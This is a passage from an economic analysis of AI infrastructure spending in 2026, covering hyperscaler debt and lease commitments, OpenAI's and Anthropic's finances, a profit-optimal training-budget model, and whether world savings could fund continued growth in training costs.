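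Much of the money already comes from bond investors. By May 2026, hyperscalers had issued about $136 billion of bonds that qualify for the main bond indices, more than in all of 2025, according to PIMCO. Other borrowers had issued another $58 billion tied to data centres. Moody's put the adjusted debt of the five hyperscalers, excluding CoreWeave, at about $770 billion in mid-2026. Its earlier figures imply about $590 billion at the start of the year, so the total rose by roughly 30% in a few months.

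Moody's thinks most hyperscalers can take on more debt, but warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually restrain the financially weaker ones. Oracle, a software and cloud company, depends more on outside money than the big four. It raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity in its 2026 financial year, IT-Online reports.

### Leases, guarantees and part-owned projects

By mid-2026, the five hyperscalers had also made $2.8 trillion of commitments that Moody's mostly leaves out of its debt figure. About $1 trillion of this was rent on data centre leases that had not yet begun. Under American accounting rules, a tenant records a lease as a liability only when it starts. A company can therefore agree in 2026 to rent a building from 2029 and show no debt for it until then.

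*Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains why leases for AI sites often include a residual value guarantee. American data centre leases traditionally lasted 10 to 15 years, but AI chips last only four to six, so hyperscalers want shorter leases that they can renew. The guarantee protects the landlord if the tenant leaves, because the tenant must pay the difference if the building is then worth less than an agreed amount.

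A company that thinks it will renew its lease but isn't sure enough can leave both the renewal and the guarantee out of its accounts. It has to count the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which means a likelihood above about 70%. It has to record the guarantee only if it will probably leave.

Meta has signed leases of this kind that begin in 2029, with an initial commitment of about $12.3 billion and guarantees covering up to $28 billion of value. If Meta left at the end of the first term and the buildings were worth $20 billion, it would owe $8 billion on top of the rent. Meta considers such a payment improbable and has recorded no liability for it. That assessment may well be right while demand is strong. But Meta is most likely to leave when the industry has too many data centres, which is also when the buildings would be worth least.

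A hyperscaler can also move much of the construction cost into a special-purpose company, a separate business that owns one project and borrows against it, or split the cost with partners by owning only part of a project. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will rent the finished buildings. Its share is $8.2 billion, and its partners have to provide the other $32.8 billion. Fitzgerald isn't sure whether even the $8.2 billion will appear in Meta's reported capex.

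Leases that had not yet begun rose from $662 billion at the end of 2025 to $1 trillion in mid-2026. Purchase commitments, which are binding orders for chips, memory and other supplies, have grown even faster. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* reports that Google's purchase commitments rose from $72.5 billion in 2025 to $707 billion by mid-2026. They reached $924 billion three months later. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's total commitments, including leases and other obligations, are now $1.08 trillion and extend beyond 2031.

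These sums are easy to count twice. When Alphabet receives a server it has ordered, the purchase commitment becomes capex, so adding commitments to a capex forecast would count that server twice. Adding different analysts' totals would also count some contracts twice. Axios reports that the bank Morgan Stanley found about $3 trillion of commitments at seven companies, including the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, and Moody's $2.8 trillion covers many of the same contracts.

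Rent causes the opposite error. Much of it never appears in capex, so capex alone understates what hyperscalers are paying for their data centres.

The companies might renegotiate some of their commitments, which are not loans. However, suppliers and landlords borrow against these contracts. A developer can use a hyperscaler's lease to get a bank loan and build the site before the hyperscaler has paid anything. The developer owes the debt, but the lender is relying on the hyperscaler's rent. If a hyperscaler cut back or asked for easier terms, some of the losses would fall on banks and private credit funds.

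### How AI developers pay

OpenAI and Anthropic have no other large business, such as an online shop or search engine, to pay for their computing. Selling shares is the simplest alternative, and it helped Anthropic cover its losses in 2025. Shareholders don't demand interest or repayment, but they own a share of the company's future earnings.

Suppliers also provide financing. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends it on that company's chips, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion. But no new money has come from outside, and the chipmaker now depends on the developer's success. PIMCO warns that demand financed this way can keep the build-out going for a while without proving that ordinary customers will pay for it. Amazon is in a similar position with Anthropic, since it owns part of the company and runs a data centre for it.

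A third method is for the developer to sign a long contract for computing with a cloud company, which builds the site. The developer must then make fixed payments for several years, even if its revenue is lower than expected. OpenAI was among the customers that signed new agreements with Amazon Web Services (AWS) around the third quarter of 2026.

The size of that bill depends mostly on how much capacity the developer wants. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and a gigawatt of servers costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. If OpenAI expanded steadily to 10 GW by the end of 2030, it would use about 6 GW on average:

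- 6 GW × 5 years × $8.5 billion = about $250 billion

Expanding to 20 GW would cost about $465 billion. These totals exclude staff costs and the cloud companies' profit, and the two targets are assumptions rather than OpenAI's plans.

The same method can forecast cash burn, the amount a company spends beyond what it takes in. If customers' payments, minus all other costs, covered 60% of the $250 billion, OpenAI would burn $100 billion by 2030. At 40%, it would burn $150 billion and have to raise the extra $50 billion from investors or lenders. A developer's need for outside money therefore depends heavily on its revenue forecast.

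### The case that the finances are sound

Grace Peters writes in a column for the newspaper *Al Bayan* that J.P. Morgan Private Bank expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach its lowest point in 2027 and become positive in 2028. One reason is that their order backlog, the work customers have contracted for but not yet received, grew by more than 140% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. She also argues that local opposition to new data centres makes existing ones more valuable, and that the companies can benefit whether computing is scarce or plentiful because they both rent it out and use it in their own products.

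Her forecast is closer to S&P's than it looks from the dates. S&P also assumes a turning point in 2028, when revenue grows faster and capex grows more slowly, but it expects cash flow to take another year to recover. S&P's group includes SpaceX, and the combined cash flow of five companies can turn positive while one or two of them are still burning cash.

Amazon's backlog of customer commitments is evidence of demand, but Amazon will receive the money only if it delivers the services and its customers can pay. The backlog was $578 billion at the end of September, with an average remaining life of 6.1 years, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026). That is roughly $95 billion a year, about half of AWS's current annual revenue. The total includes both orders from profitable retailers and riskier ones from AI developers that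 have to raise money first, without separating them.

The evidence for slowing capex is mixed. Peters notes that three of the largest hyperscalers spent less than analysts expected in the third quarter, and that analysts raised their forecasts for the next 12 months by the smallest amount since late 2023. But Amazon spent about $20 billion more than expected, and the big four's total was 22% higher than in the previous quarter. Microsoft cut its guidance for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. If the big four spend $1 trillion in 2027, their capex will grow by about 37%, much less than the recent 84%, but they will still need $270 billion more than in 2026.

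The strongest part of the optimistic case is the companies' financial starting position. They have large businesses outside AI, and even after a year of heavy spending Alphabet holds $265 billion in cash and securities. They can probably finance a few more years of negative free cash flow. AI developers and smaller cloud companies would need constant access to investors to do the same.

### Railways and telecoms

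AI capital spending is close to 2% of American GDP in 2026, according to Peters. She also cites Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, who estimates that investment in AI infrastructure and chips will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. This would average 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on building its railways. However, most of the $10.3 trillion has not yet been spent, so this compares a forecast with a completed boom.

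Dividing by American GDP also overstates the burden, because the hyperscalers build and earn money all over the world. The same spending is less than 1% of world output. On the other hand, railway track lasted for decades, while AI chips wear out or become outdated within about six years, so a company that stops buying them soon has much less computing power.

PIMCO considers the telecoms boom of the late 1990s a closer parallel. American investment in equipment and software, a category far broader than AI or telecoms, is on course to exceed its peak share of GDP from that period. Telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that arrived much later than they had expected, and many investors lost their money in the meantime. Equipment makers had made the boom look healthier by lending to their own customers.

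In May 2026, PIMCO judged the hyperscalers much stronger than telecom companies had been at a similar stage, and expected their capex to take a smaller share of operating cash flow than telecom capex had. The picture has become less reassuring since then. The big four's trailing 12-month free cash flow fell by 59% between the second and third quarters, and Amazon's net spending on property and equipment reached 125% of its operating cash flow over the year.

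### How much of the spending serves training

Only a minority of this capex pays for training, but company accounts don't give the share. They divide spending by type of asset or by line of business. Alphabet reports that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres, but the same server can train a model one month and answer customers' requests the next. Amazon's capex also includes warehouses, and AWS accounted for $51 billion of its $79 billion in the third quarter. When a cloud company rents chips to an AI developer, only the developer knows exactly what the chips are used for.

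Alphabet's accounts also show a $7.7 billion operating loss in the third quarter for "Alphabet-level activities", which the company attributes mainly to AI research and development. This comes closer to measuring spending on training, but it is an operating loss rather than capex, and research and development covers more than training.

Estimates of how AI companies use their computing give a rough range for spending on training. If all of the big four's $730 billion for 2026 went to AI, and training took a third of it, training would account for about $240 billion. Final training runs alone, at the 5% OpenAI's figures suggest, would account for about $37 billion. Both figures are too high to the extent that the money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services. Both are also shares of capital spending, so neither is the cost of the models trained in 2026.

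## Testing whether the spending can earn back its cost

The big four's capital expenditure for 2026 will cost them about $180 billion in its first year of use, before they pay for electricity or staff. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate. The data centres need other business to cover the gap of about $72 billion. The gap doesn't show that the spending is a mistake, because most of the new computing serves other customers.

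### What a year of capex costs

The companies plan to spend about $730 billion. Suppose that two thirds of it buys equipment that lasts five years and one third buys buildings that last twenty. The companies also need a return on the money they have tied up, to match what lenders and shareholders could earn elsewhere at similar risk. At a cost of capital of 10%, the first year costs:

- depreciation of equipment: $486.7 billion ÷ 5 = $97.3 billion
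- depreciation of buildings: $243.3 billion ÷ 20 = $12.2 billion
- cost of capital: $730 billion × 10% = $73 billion
- total: $182.5 billion

The cost of capital falls each year as the assets lose value. The last column of the table instead spreads the whole cost evenly over each asset's life, as a mortgage does.

| Life of equipment | Depreciation per year | First-year total | Level yearly payment |
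|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $174 billion | $247 billion | $224 billion |
| 5 years | $110 billion | $183 billion | $157 billion |
| 7 years | $82 billion | $155 billion | $129 billion |

Running costs add little. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical 1 GW data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The full $730 billion would buy about 19 GW of such sites, which would cost $17 billion a year to operate. That would bring the first-year total to about $200 billion, or 27 cents per dollar of capex.

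The two-thirds split is close to Alphabet's. Fitzgerald reports that the company expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years and its data centres seven to 40. Spreading the $487 billion of equipment over six years instead of four cuts yearly depreciation from $122 billion to $81 billion, which raises reported profit by $41 billion without changing cash flow. An owner should retire a chip when it earns less than it costs to run, or when a newer chip would earn more from the same power and floor space. The rise in GPU rents in early 2026 suggests that older chips can stay useful for longer while computing is scarce. If supply catches up, their value could fall quickly.

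These figures cover only the assets the companies buy in 2026, but their revenue also has to pay for earlier purchases. If the companies spent $730 billion every year, then in the fifth year they would have to cover about $550 billion in depreciation on five years of purchases, plus a return of about $255 billion on the assets' remaining value. The yearly cost would be roughly $800 billion, even without any growth in capex.

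### What the two largest developers earn

Anthropic published its results as it prepared to go public, and its third-quarter accounts are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI's figures are less certain. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the revenue figure to an unnamed person, and *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) takes the losses from press reports about an investor presentation.

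| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | –109% | 15% |
| Status of the figures | Unnamed sources | Company filing, unaudited |

The two operating losses may not be comparable. A margin of –109% on $10 billion of revenue is a loss of $10.9 billion, so OpenAI's reported loss appears to be already adjusted. Anthropic's adjusted figure, which excludes share-based pay and charges for a donation programme, is a profit of about $2.5 billion.

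The companies also count revenue differently. When a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic's model, Anthropic records the whole sale as revenue. OpenAI records only its share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article from the Russian technology site iXBT. If cloud partners handled 40% of Anthropic's sales and kept a quarter of the price, Anthropic's revenue under OpenAI's method would be $15.3 billion instead of $17 billion.

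Accounting also affects OpenAI's annualised revenue, which the company told investors in September was about $50 billion. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that this replaced an earlier figure of about $70 billion, partly because of a different accounting treatment. The lower figure is more consistent with quarterly revenue of $10 billion.

Anthropic's net loss doesn't show whether its models earn back their cost, because most of the loss is a non-cash charge. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $94.3 billion of the loss came from notes Anthropic had sold that investors can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that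 increase as a loss for Anthropic.

### Whether revenue covers the compute

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 59 cents for each dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2025, it spent $2.33 billion on compute and had $1.16 billion in revenue, or about $2 for each dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion and had $16.3 billion in revenue, or 55 cents per dollar, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

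The slight rise in the third quarter came from compute that Anthropic bought at short notice. It spent $5 billion, about half of the quarter's compute bill, on short-term contracts that cost much more than its multi-year ones. If longer contracts had made that compute a fifth cheaper, the company would have made an operating profit of about $0.4 billion instead of a loss.

Training is an investment, so its cost should also be compared with later sales. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on research and training compute at $4.1 billion. In the next six months, the company's revenue exceeded its entire compute bill by $7.3 billion, even though that bill included training newer models. Counting only compute costs, Anthropic therefore earned back the 2025 outlay within half a year. After also paying staff and cloud partners, it made an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. But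 the loss came from expanding quickly, and older models could apparently earn back their cost.

This is one company in an unusually good year. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centre plans and found that much of it dated from early 2026, before the company's revenue surged. The lenders' judgement has held up so far, but their loans were not evidence that customers would come.

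Anthropic now has to keep growing for its revenue to cover what it has promised to pay. It has agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and some of the rest extends to 2045. To keep compute at 59 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue that year. Starting from $17 billion a quarter, it would have to grow by about 24% every quarter. It grew by 47% in the latest quarter and 144% in the one before, so the target looks reachable, but growth is slowing quickly. Without that growth, Anthropic could still pay the year's bill with money from investors instead of customers, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

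OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That averages $12.5 billion a quarter, more than its third-quarter revenue.

OpenAI's path to breaking even depends on how long it can keep up its recent revenue growth. A loss of $10.1 billion at a margin of –150% implies second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion and costs of $16.8 billion. In the third quarter, revenue rose by almost half and costs rose by 24%, to $20.9 billion. If both rates continued, OpenAI would break even in about a year. If revenue grew by 30% a quarter and costs still grew by 24%, it would take about four years. Losses would grow much larger in the meantime, because revenue and costs would both be far higher.

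### Counting each dollar once

Cloud partners own virtually all of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The $10 billion that Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter therefore helps pay for chips already included in another company's capex. Adding the developers' compute bills to hyperscalers' capex counts the same chips twice.

Revenue can overlap in the same way. Suppose a company pays Anthropic $100 to use Claude, and Anthropic pays Amazon $59 of that for the compute. Anthropic and Amazon report $159 of revenue between them, but the customer has paid only $100. That $100 has to cover the chips, Anthropic's staff and both companies' profits.

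Up to a third of the money in Anthropic's cloud contracts with Amazon and Google could come from those companies' own investments in Anthropic rather than from paying customers. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud. Google has promised Anthropic up to $40 billion and expects about $121 billion in return.

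A sound calculation compares what final customers pay with what the physical assets cost. Final customers of OpenAI and Anthropic pay at most roughly $108 billion a year, the two developers' annualised revenue. Only part of this reaches the owners of the data centres. The developers' compute spending of about $90 billion a year is closer to what the owners receive, but investors cover some of it.

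The two developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute, so neither sum should be compared with the whole $200 billion. Google and Meta also use their chips to rank search results, choose advertisements and run their own models, and they don't report how much revenue the chips add.

AWS is a cleaner test because it sells computing directly. Its annual revenue is roughly $190 billion, and its third-quarter capex of $51 billion is about $204 billion a year. At 27 cents per dollar, a year of that capex costs about $56 billion in its first year of use. AWS would have to grow by about 29% to bring in that much extra revenue. Amazon believes AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40% would add about $76 billion in 2027, leaving $20 billion for staff, research, tax and extra profit.

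Amazon can therefore pass the test, but only by a small margin, since growth of 25% would not be enough. The test is strict in one respect, because some of the capex pays for buildings that will earn revenue only after 2027. But part of AWS's growth comes from developers who spend investors' money.

### A model of the most profitable training budget

Company accounts show whether past spending has been profitable, but not how fast a developer should increase its spending. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) combines scaling laws with a standard economic model of a firm to find the training budget that maximises profit.

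In their model, a single firm trains a language model and sells its output by the token. The quality of the model, q, depends on the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

- q = the smaller of a × N^α and b × D^β

The firm has to increase weights and data together, because more weights are useless without more data. The numbers a and b measure how efficiently the training methods use weights and data. If α and β are about 0.3, as Hao and Merrill assume, doubling quality takes about 100 times the compute.

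Each potential buyer has a minimum quality below which the model is useless to them. A law firm might need far fewer errors than a student, for example. As quality rises, more buyers find the model worth paying for, and the firm can charge more. The highest price it could charge is proportional to:

- f(q) = (1 − q^−γ) ÷ γ, or ln(q) when γ = 0

The number γ determines how quickly demand for extra quality diminishes. If γ is −1, the highest price more than doubles when q rises from 10 to 20, because demand rises in a straight line with quality. The same rise in q increases the highest price by 30% if γ is 0, and by only 6% if γ is 1. Hao and Merrill treat 0 as a reasonable but very uncertain default.

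The firm chooses N, D and the number of tokens it sells, T, to maximise:

- profit = T × (ω × f(q) − δ × T) − (6 × N × D + 2 × N × T) ÷ E

The first part is revenue, where ω sets the general level of prices and δ measures how much the firm has to cut its price to sell more tokens. The second part is the cost of training and inference, which is the compute they use in FLOP divided by E, the number of FLOP a dollar buys.

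A better model lets the firm both charge more and sell more, so its profit before training costs rises roughly with the square of f(q). If γ is −1, doubling quality from 10 to 20 multiplies this profit by about 4.5 but takes 100 times the compute, which is a poor return unless compute gets cheaper or methods improve. The most profitable budget therefore grows only as fast as those improvements allow.

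Hao and Merrill take the rates of improvement from Epoch AI, with E growing 1.37-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. They derive these upper bounds on how fast the most profitable training expenditure can grow each year:

| Demand for quality | Hardware keeps improving | Hardware stalls |
|---|---|---|
| γ = −1 (not diminishing) | 7.59-fold | 4.66-fold |
| γ = 0 (diminishing) | 4.11-fold | 3-fold |

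With α at exactly 0.3, their formulas give 8.6 and 4.8 for the top row. The discrepancy doesn't affect any of the comparisons that follow.

### Dollars and FLOP

Hao and Merrill compare the bounds with the observed growth in training compute, which is fivefold a year. Because this exceeds the 4.11-fold bound, they conclude that spending is growing too fast if γ is 0. They calculate that the present pace could be optimal only if γ were −0.77 or lower.

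But the comparison mixes units. The training expenditure in the model is in dollars, while the fivefold growth is in FLOP. If a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing each year, fivefold growth in FLOP requires less than fivefold growth in spending:

- 5 ÷ 1.37 = 3.65

The 3.65-fold figure is close to Epoch AI's direct estimate that the cost of training runs grows 3.5-fold a year. It is below the 4.11-fold bound, so the model no longer rules out the present pace at γ = 0. Replacing 5 with 3.65 in Hao and Merrill's equation moves the break-even value of γ from −0.77 to about −0.62. Hao and Merrill do not make this correction, but it follows from their definition of cost.

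The corrected figure doesn't prove that spending is optimal, because growth below the upper bound can still be too fast, and this bound is very loose. As γ approaches 0 from below, Hao and Merrill's general formula falls towards 1.37-fold growth a year, but their separate formula for γ = 0 gives 4.11-fold growth. There is no economic reason for such a jump. Hao and Merrill acknowledge that tighter bounds should be possible.

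Solving the profit equation approximately, without the bounds, gives a much stricter answer. If the cost of serving customers is small compared with the price they pay, the most profitable training budget at γ = 0 is:

- training budget = α × ω² × ln(q) ÷ (4 × δ)

This budget rises by only 30% when quality doubles from 10 to 20, so 3.65-fold growth every year would be far too fast. At γ = −1, the same approach gives about 5.5-fold growth a year. The break-even value of γ is about −0.82, at which doubling quality from 10 to 20 raises the highest price by about 90%. The present pace is therefore profitable in this model only if customers' demand for better models hardly diminishes. The model can't settle the argument, mainly because nobody has measured γ.

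### What the model leaves out

The model's market has a fixed size, but the real one is growing quickly. In the formula for γ = 0, tripling the number of buyers would justify tripling the training budget, even if quality stayed the same. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, as You and Bye report, and part of that growth came from new customers. Growth in the number of customers could justify rapid growth in training budgets for a few years, but not after most potential customers have signed up.

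The firm also has no competitors. Suppose a market offers $60 billion of profit before training costs, and a model good enough to serve it costs $20 billion to train. A monopolist would keep $40 billion, but three companies that each trained such a model and shared the market would together keep nothing, even without cutting prices. In practice, developers do cut prices. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, and The Straits Times credits part of OpenAI's recovery to "aggressive price cuts". Yet competition may make developers spend more on training, since a company that falls behind can lose the customers it already has. Spending can then grow faster than is profitable for the industry as a whole.

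In the model, every training run succeeds, but Anthropic warns investors that it can't guarantee that any given run will succeed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If one run in five failed, each successful AI model would cost 25% more.

Hao and Merrill consider a shortage of data separately. If a developer has already used all the available text, better hardware makes the same training run cheaper but gives no reason for a larger one. The most profitable budget would then fall by 27% a year at the recent rate of hardware improvement, and any growth in spending would be excessive. Such a shortage is probably still some way off. Even Sevilla and colleagues' lowest estimate of the data available by 2030 would be enough, on the Chinchilla formula, for a run about 80 times the size of Grok 4's. Reinforcement learning can also generate its own practice material, a source of data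 that Hao and Merrill's model doesn't include.

On the other hand, AI could speed up its own development by helping researchers increase the yearly gains in hardware and methods, which the model holds fixed. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that AI progress will accelerate for this reason before 2030, and equally plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow it. Rijo reports that Anthropic has told investors it may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. This is a risk warning based on internal estimates, and the company hasn't yet shown such an acceleration in its results. Faster progress wouldn't guarantee higher profits, because competitors could use similar methods and customers would still have to want the extra quality.

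### Altman's case and Dettmers's case

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in the 2025 blog post *Three Observations* that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Hao and Merrill quote his two main premises. The first is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that lower prices lead to much more use. The second is that the value of AI to society rises faster than exponentially as its intelligence increases linearly.

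The first premise helps developers only if use grows faster than prices fall. After a tenfold price cut, customers have to buy more than ten times as much before revenue rises. Axios reports that total spending on compute keeps climbing although each unit costs less. Anthropic's revenue also rose by $5.4 billion in its latest quarter, even after the $600 million of price cuts and discounts, so lower prices offset only about a tenth of the gain. Meta describes its Muse model as very expensive to run but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which it says would make Muse profitable once its revenue is large enough.

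Altman's second premise is harder to test because he doesn't define intelligence or value precisely. A rough test can start from the estimate that ten times the training compute lets a model complete tasks 2.8 times as long, at about 6.4 times the cost. To keep pace with cost, revenue has to rise with task length to the power of about 1.8, so doubling task length has to bring in about 3.5 times the revenue. Total revenue growth is weak evidence that it does, because revenue has also risen as more people have heard of the products and companies have learned to use them.

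Hao and Merrill point out that Altman leads a company that needs investors to believe his argument. But they also find that exponential growth in spending could be profitable in their model if hardware and methods keep improving exponentially and data doesn't run out. Their model assumes that demand never rises faster than quality, which excludes Altman's strongest claim. Someone who accepted that claim would set γ below −1, and the case for more spending would be stronger than in any row of the table.

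The AI researcher Tim Dettmers argued in 2025 that physical limits will probably stall gains in hardware efficiency, which would limit how far developers can scale their models. Hao and Merrill agree that fivefold growth would then exceed what is profitable, even at γ = −1. Their comparison is correct in this case despite the difference in units, because if a dollar no longer buys more computing each year, fivefold growth in FLOP also means fivefold growth in spending, which is above both 4.66 and 3. A developer whose budget grew 3.65-fold would stay below the higher bound, but its compute would also grow only 3.65-fold.

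Recent prices don't show such a stall. Performance per dollar tends to jump when a new generation of chips arrives, so one flat year would not be convincing evidence that Dettmers is right. The stall would have to last through a full change of generation.

A stall would also help companies that already own data centres. Chips lose much of their value because better ones replace them. If no better ones appeared, companies could earn money from their existing chips until they broke. If the equipment bought in 2026 lasted ten years instead of five, its owners' first-year cost would fall from $183 billion to $134 billion.

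## Weighing the claim on savings in ageing societies

AI capital expenditure of about $1 trillion in 2026 is roughly 3% of what the world saves in a year. If training runs kept growing at their recent pace, by late 2033 a single run would cost more than the world saves in a year. Ageing populations affect the supply of capital too slowly to change that date much. Government borrowing to pay for pensions and health care could matter more, because it competes for the same savings.

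### Why investment needs saving

People and governments consume part of what the world produces each year. The rest is saving, and investment is the part of output that goes into buildings, machines and other long-lived assets. For the world as a whole, the two are equal by definition. A single country can invest more than it saves if foreigners lend it the difference. The United States will save 17.7% of its GDP in 2026 and invest 21.4%, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026).

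A company draws on saving even when it doesn't borrow. If Alphabet buys servers out of its profits, it uses money it could have paid to shareholders, who might have lent it to a housebuilder. Rising share prices add to wealth without adding to saving. A pension fund that sells government bonds to buy a data centre's debt doesn't create any saving either, because somebody else then has to hold those bonds.

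The real interest rate (the rate after inflation) adjusts until saving equals investment. Suppose that at a real rate of 2%, savers offer $33 trillion and borrowers want $34 trillion. Lenders can then charge more. As the rate rises to 2.5%, some borrowers drop their plans and some households save a little more, until the two amounts match. An AI boom would therefore make capital more expensive for all borrowers long before it used up the world's savings.

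### How much of the world's saving AI takes

The IMF projects world GDP of $126.3 trillion for 2026, at market exchange rates, and a saving rate of 26.2%:

- $126.3 trillion × 26.2% = $33.1 trillion

| Capital expenditure | Amount | Share of world GDP | Share of world saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | $730 billion | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| All AI, 2026 (Epoch AI) | about $1 trillion | 0.8% | 3.0% |
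| Six companies, 2027 (S&P) | $1.3 trillion | 1.0% | 3.7% |

AI spending looks like a heavier burden when compared with American saving alone. It is nearly 2% of American GDP, which equals about 11% of what the country saves. This comparison overstates the strain, partly because the United States also borrows from abroad, but it helps explain why the boom could affect American borrowers first.

AI spending also takes a larger share of the growth in world saving than of total saving. The IMF's projections imply that world saving will rise by about $1.6 trillion in 2027. If the big four raise their capex from $730 billion to $1 trillion, the extra $270 billion will take about a sixth of that increase.

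All these figures use gross saving, much of which only replaces assets that wear out. If replacement takes 15% of world output, net saving is about 11% of output, or $14 trillion, and AI capex is 7% of that. Gross saving is still the right comparison, because AI capex is also gross spending, some of which replaces old chips.

### The savings ceiling

On the trend used earlier to price training runs, each tenfold increase in compute takes 1.4 years and multiplies the cost by about 6.4. The table extends that trend and compares the costs with the $33.1 trillion the world saves in 2026. The last two columns assume that a developer's total research compute costs ten times as much as its final training run, as OpenAI's did in 2024.

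| Training compute (FLOP) | Date on trend | Final run | Share of world saving | All research compute | Share of world saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁹ | late 2029 | $180 billion | 0.5% | $1.8 trillion | 5% |
| 5 × 10³⁰ | early 2031 | $1.1 trillion | 3% | $11 trillion | 33% |
| 5 × 10³¹ | late 2032 | $7.3 trillion | 22% | $73 trillion | 220% |
| 5 × 10³² | early 2034 | $47 trillion | 140% | $470 trillion | 1,400% |

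The final run passes the ceiling around November 2033, between the fifth and sixth tenfold increases from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Counting all research compute moves that date 21 months earlier, to early 2032. If hardware stopped getting cheaper, the final run alone would reach the ceiling in spring 2032, between the fourth and fifth tenfold increases.

If world saving grows as fast as the IMF projects GDP will, it will rise from $33 trillion to about $48 trillion by 2034. Training costs would then overtake saving only about three months later than if saving stayed at $33 trillion.

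Savers also have to finance the hardware up front. For the 5 × 10³⁰ run, the hardware would cost about $13 trillion, or 40% of world saving in 2026. But the same machines can run the developer's experiments for the rest of their service life, so multiplying the hardware cost by ten to cover research would count the machines twice.

No developer could get near the ceiling, because housing, roads, factories and power stations already use nearly all of the world's saving. If savers gave one developer's research a tenth of the total, or $3.3 trillion a year, the developer would need all of it by spring 2030 if the trend continued. A tenth is an extremely generous assumption, since it is more than three times what the whole industry spends on AI assets today.

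### The argument that ageing makes capital scarcer

People tend to save while they work and spend their savings after they retire. As a society ages, more people draw on their savings and fewer add to them. In the best-known version of this argument, the 2020 book *The Great Demographic Reversal*, Charles Goodhart and Manoj Pradhan expect saving to fall by more than investment as populations age, which would raise real interest rates.

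In a 2024 Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives as *AI Could Have a Surprising Effect on Interest Rates*, the economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to increase demand for chips, power stations and newly worthwhile projects such as desalination plants. He expects saving to lag behind, partly because ageing societies are spending their accumulated wealth. If AI could do most human work, he thinks, it could plausibly raise investment by 5% or more of American GDP within a fairly short period. Real rates would then stay high for several decades, until the new wealth replenished the world's savings. Cowen calls this "more a guess than a prediction".

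Governments add to the pressure by borrowing to pay for old age. In the United States, Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public programmes for pensions and health care, cost about 11% of GDP in 2024. *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025) projects that ageing alone will raise their cost to 14% of GDP by 2050 and nearly 20% by 2100. With no change in taxes or benefits, the government's deficit before interest would grow from 3.4% of GDP to 7% in 2055 and 12.2% in 2100. A deficit that pays for consumption reduces the country's saving, leaving less for private investment.

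Many governments already have large debts. IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva said in October 2026 that global public debt was close to its highest level since the Second World War and might soon exceed 100% of world GDP, according to China Securities Journal's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026).

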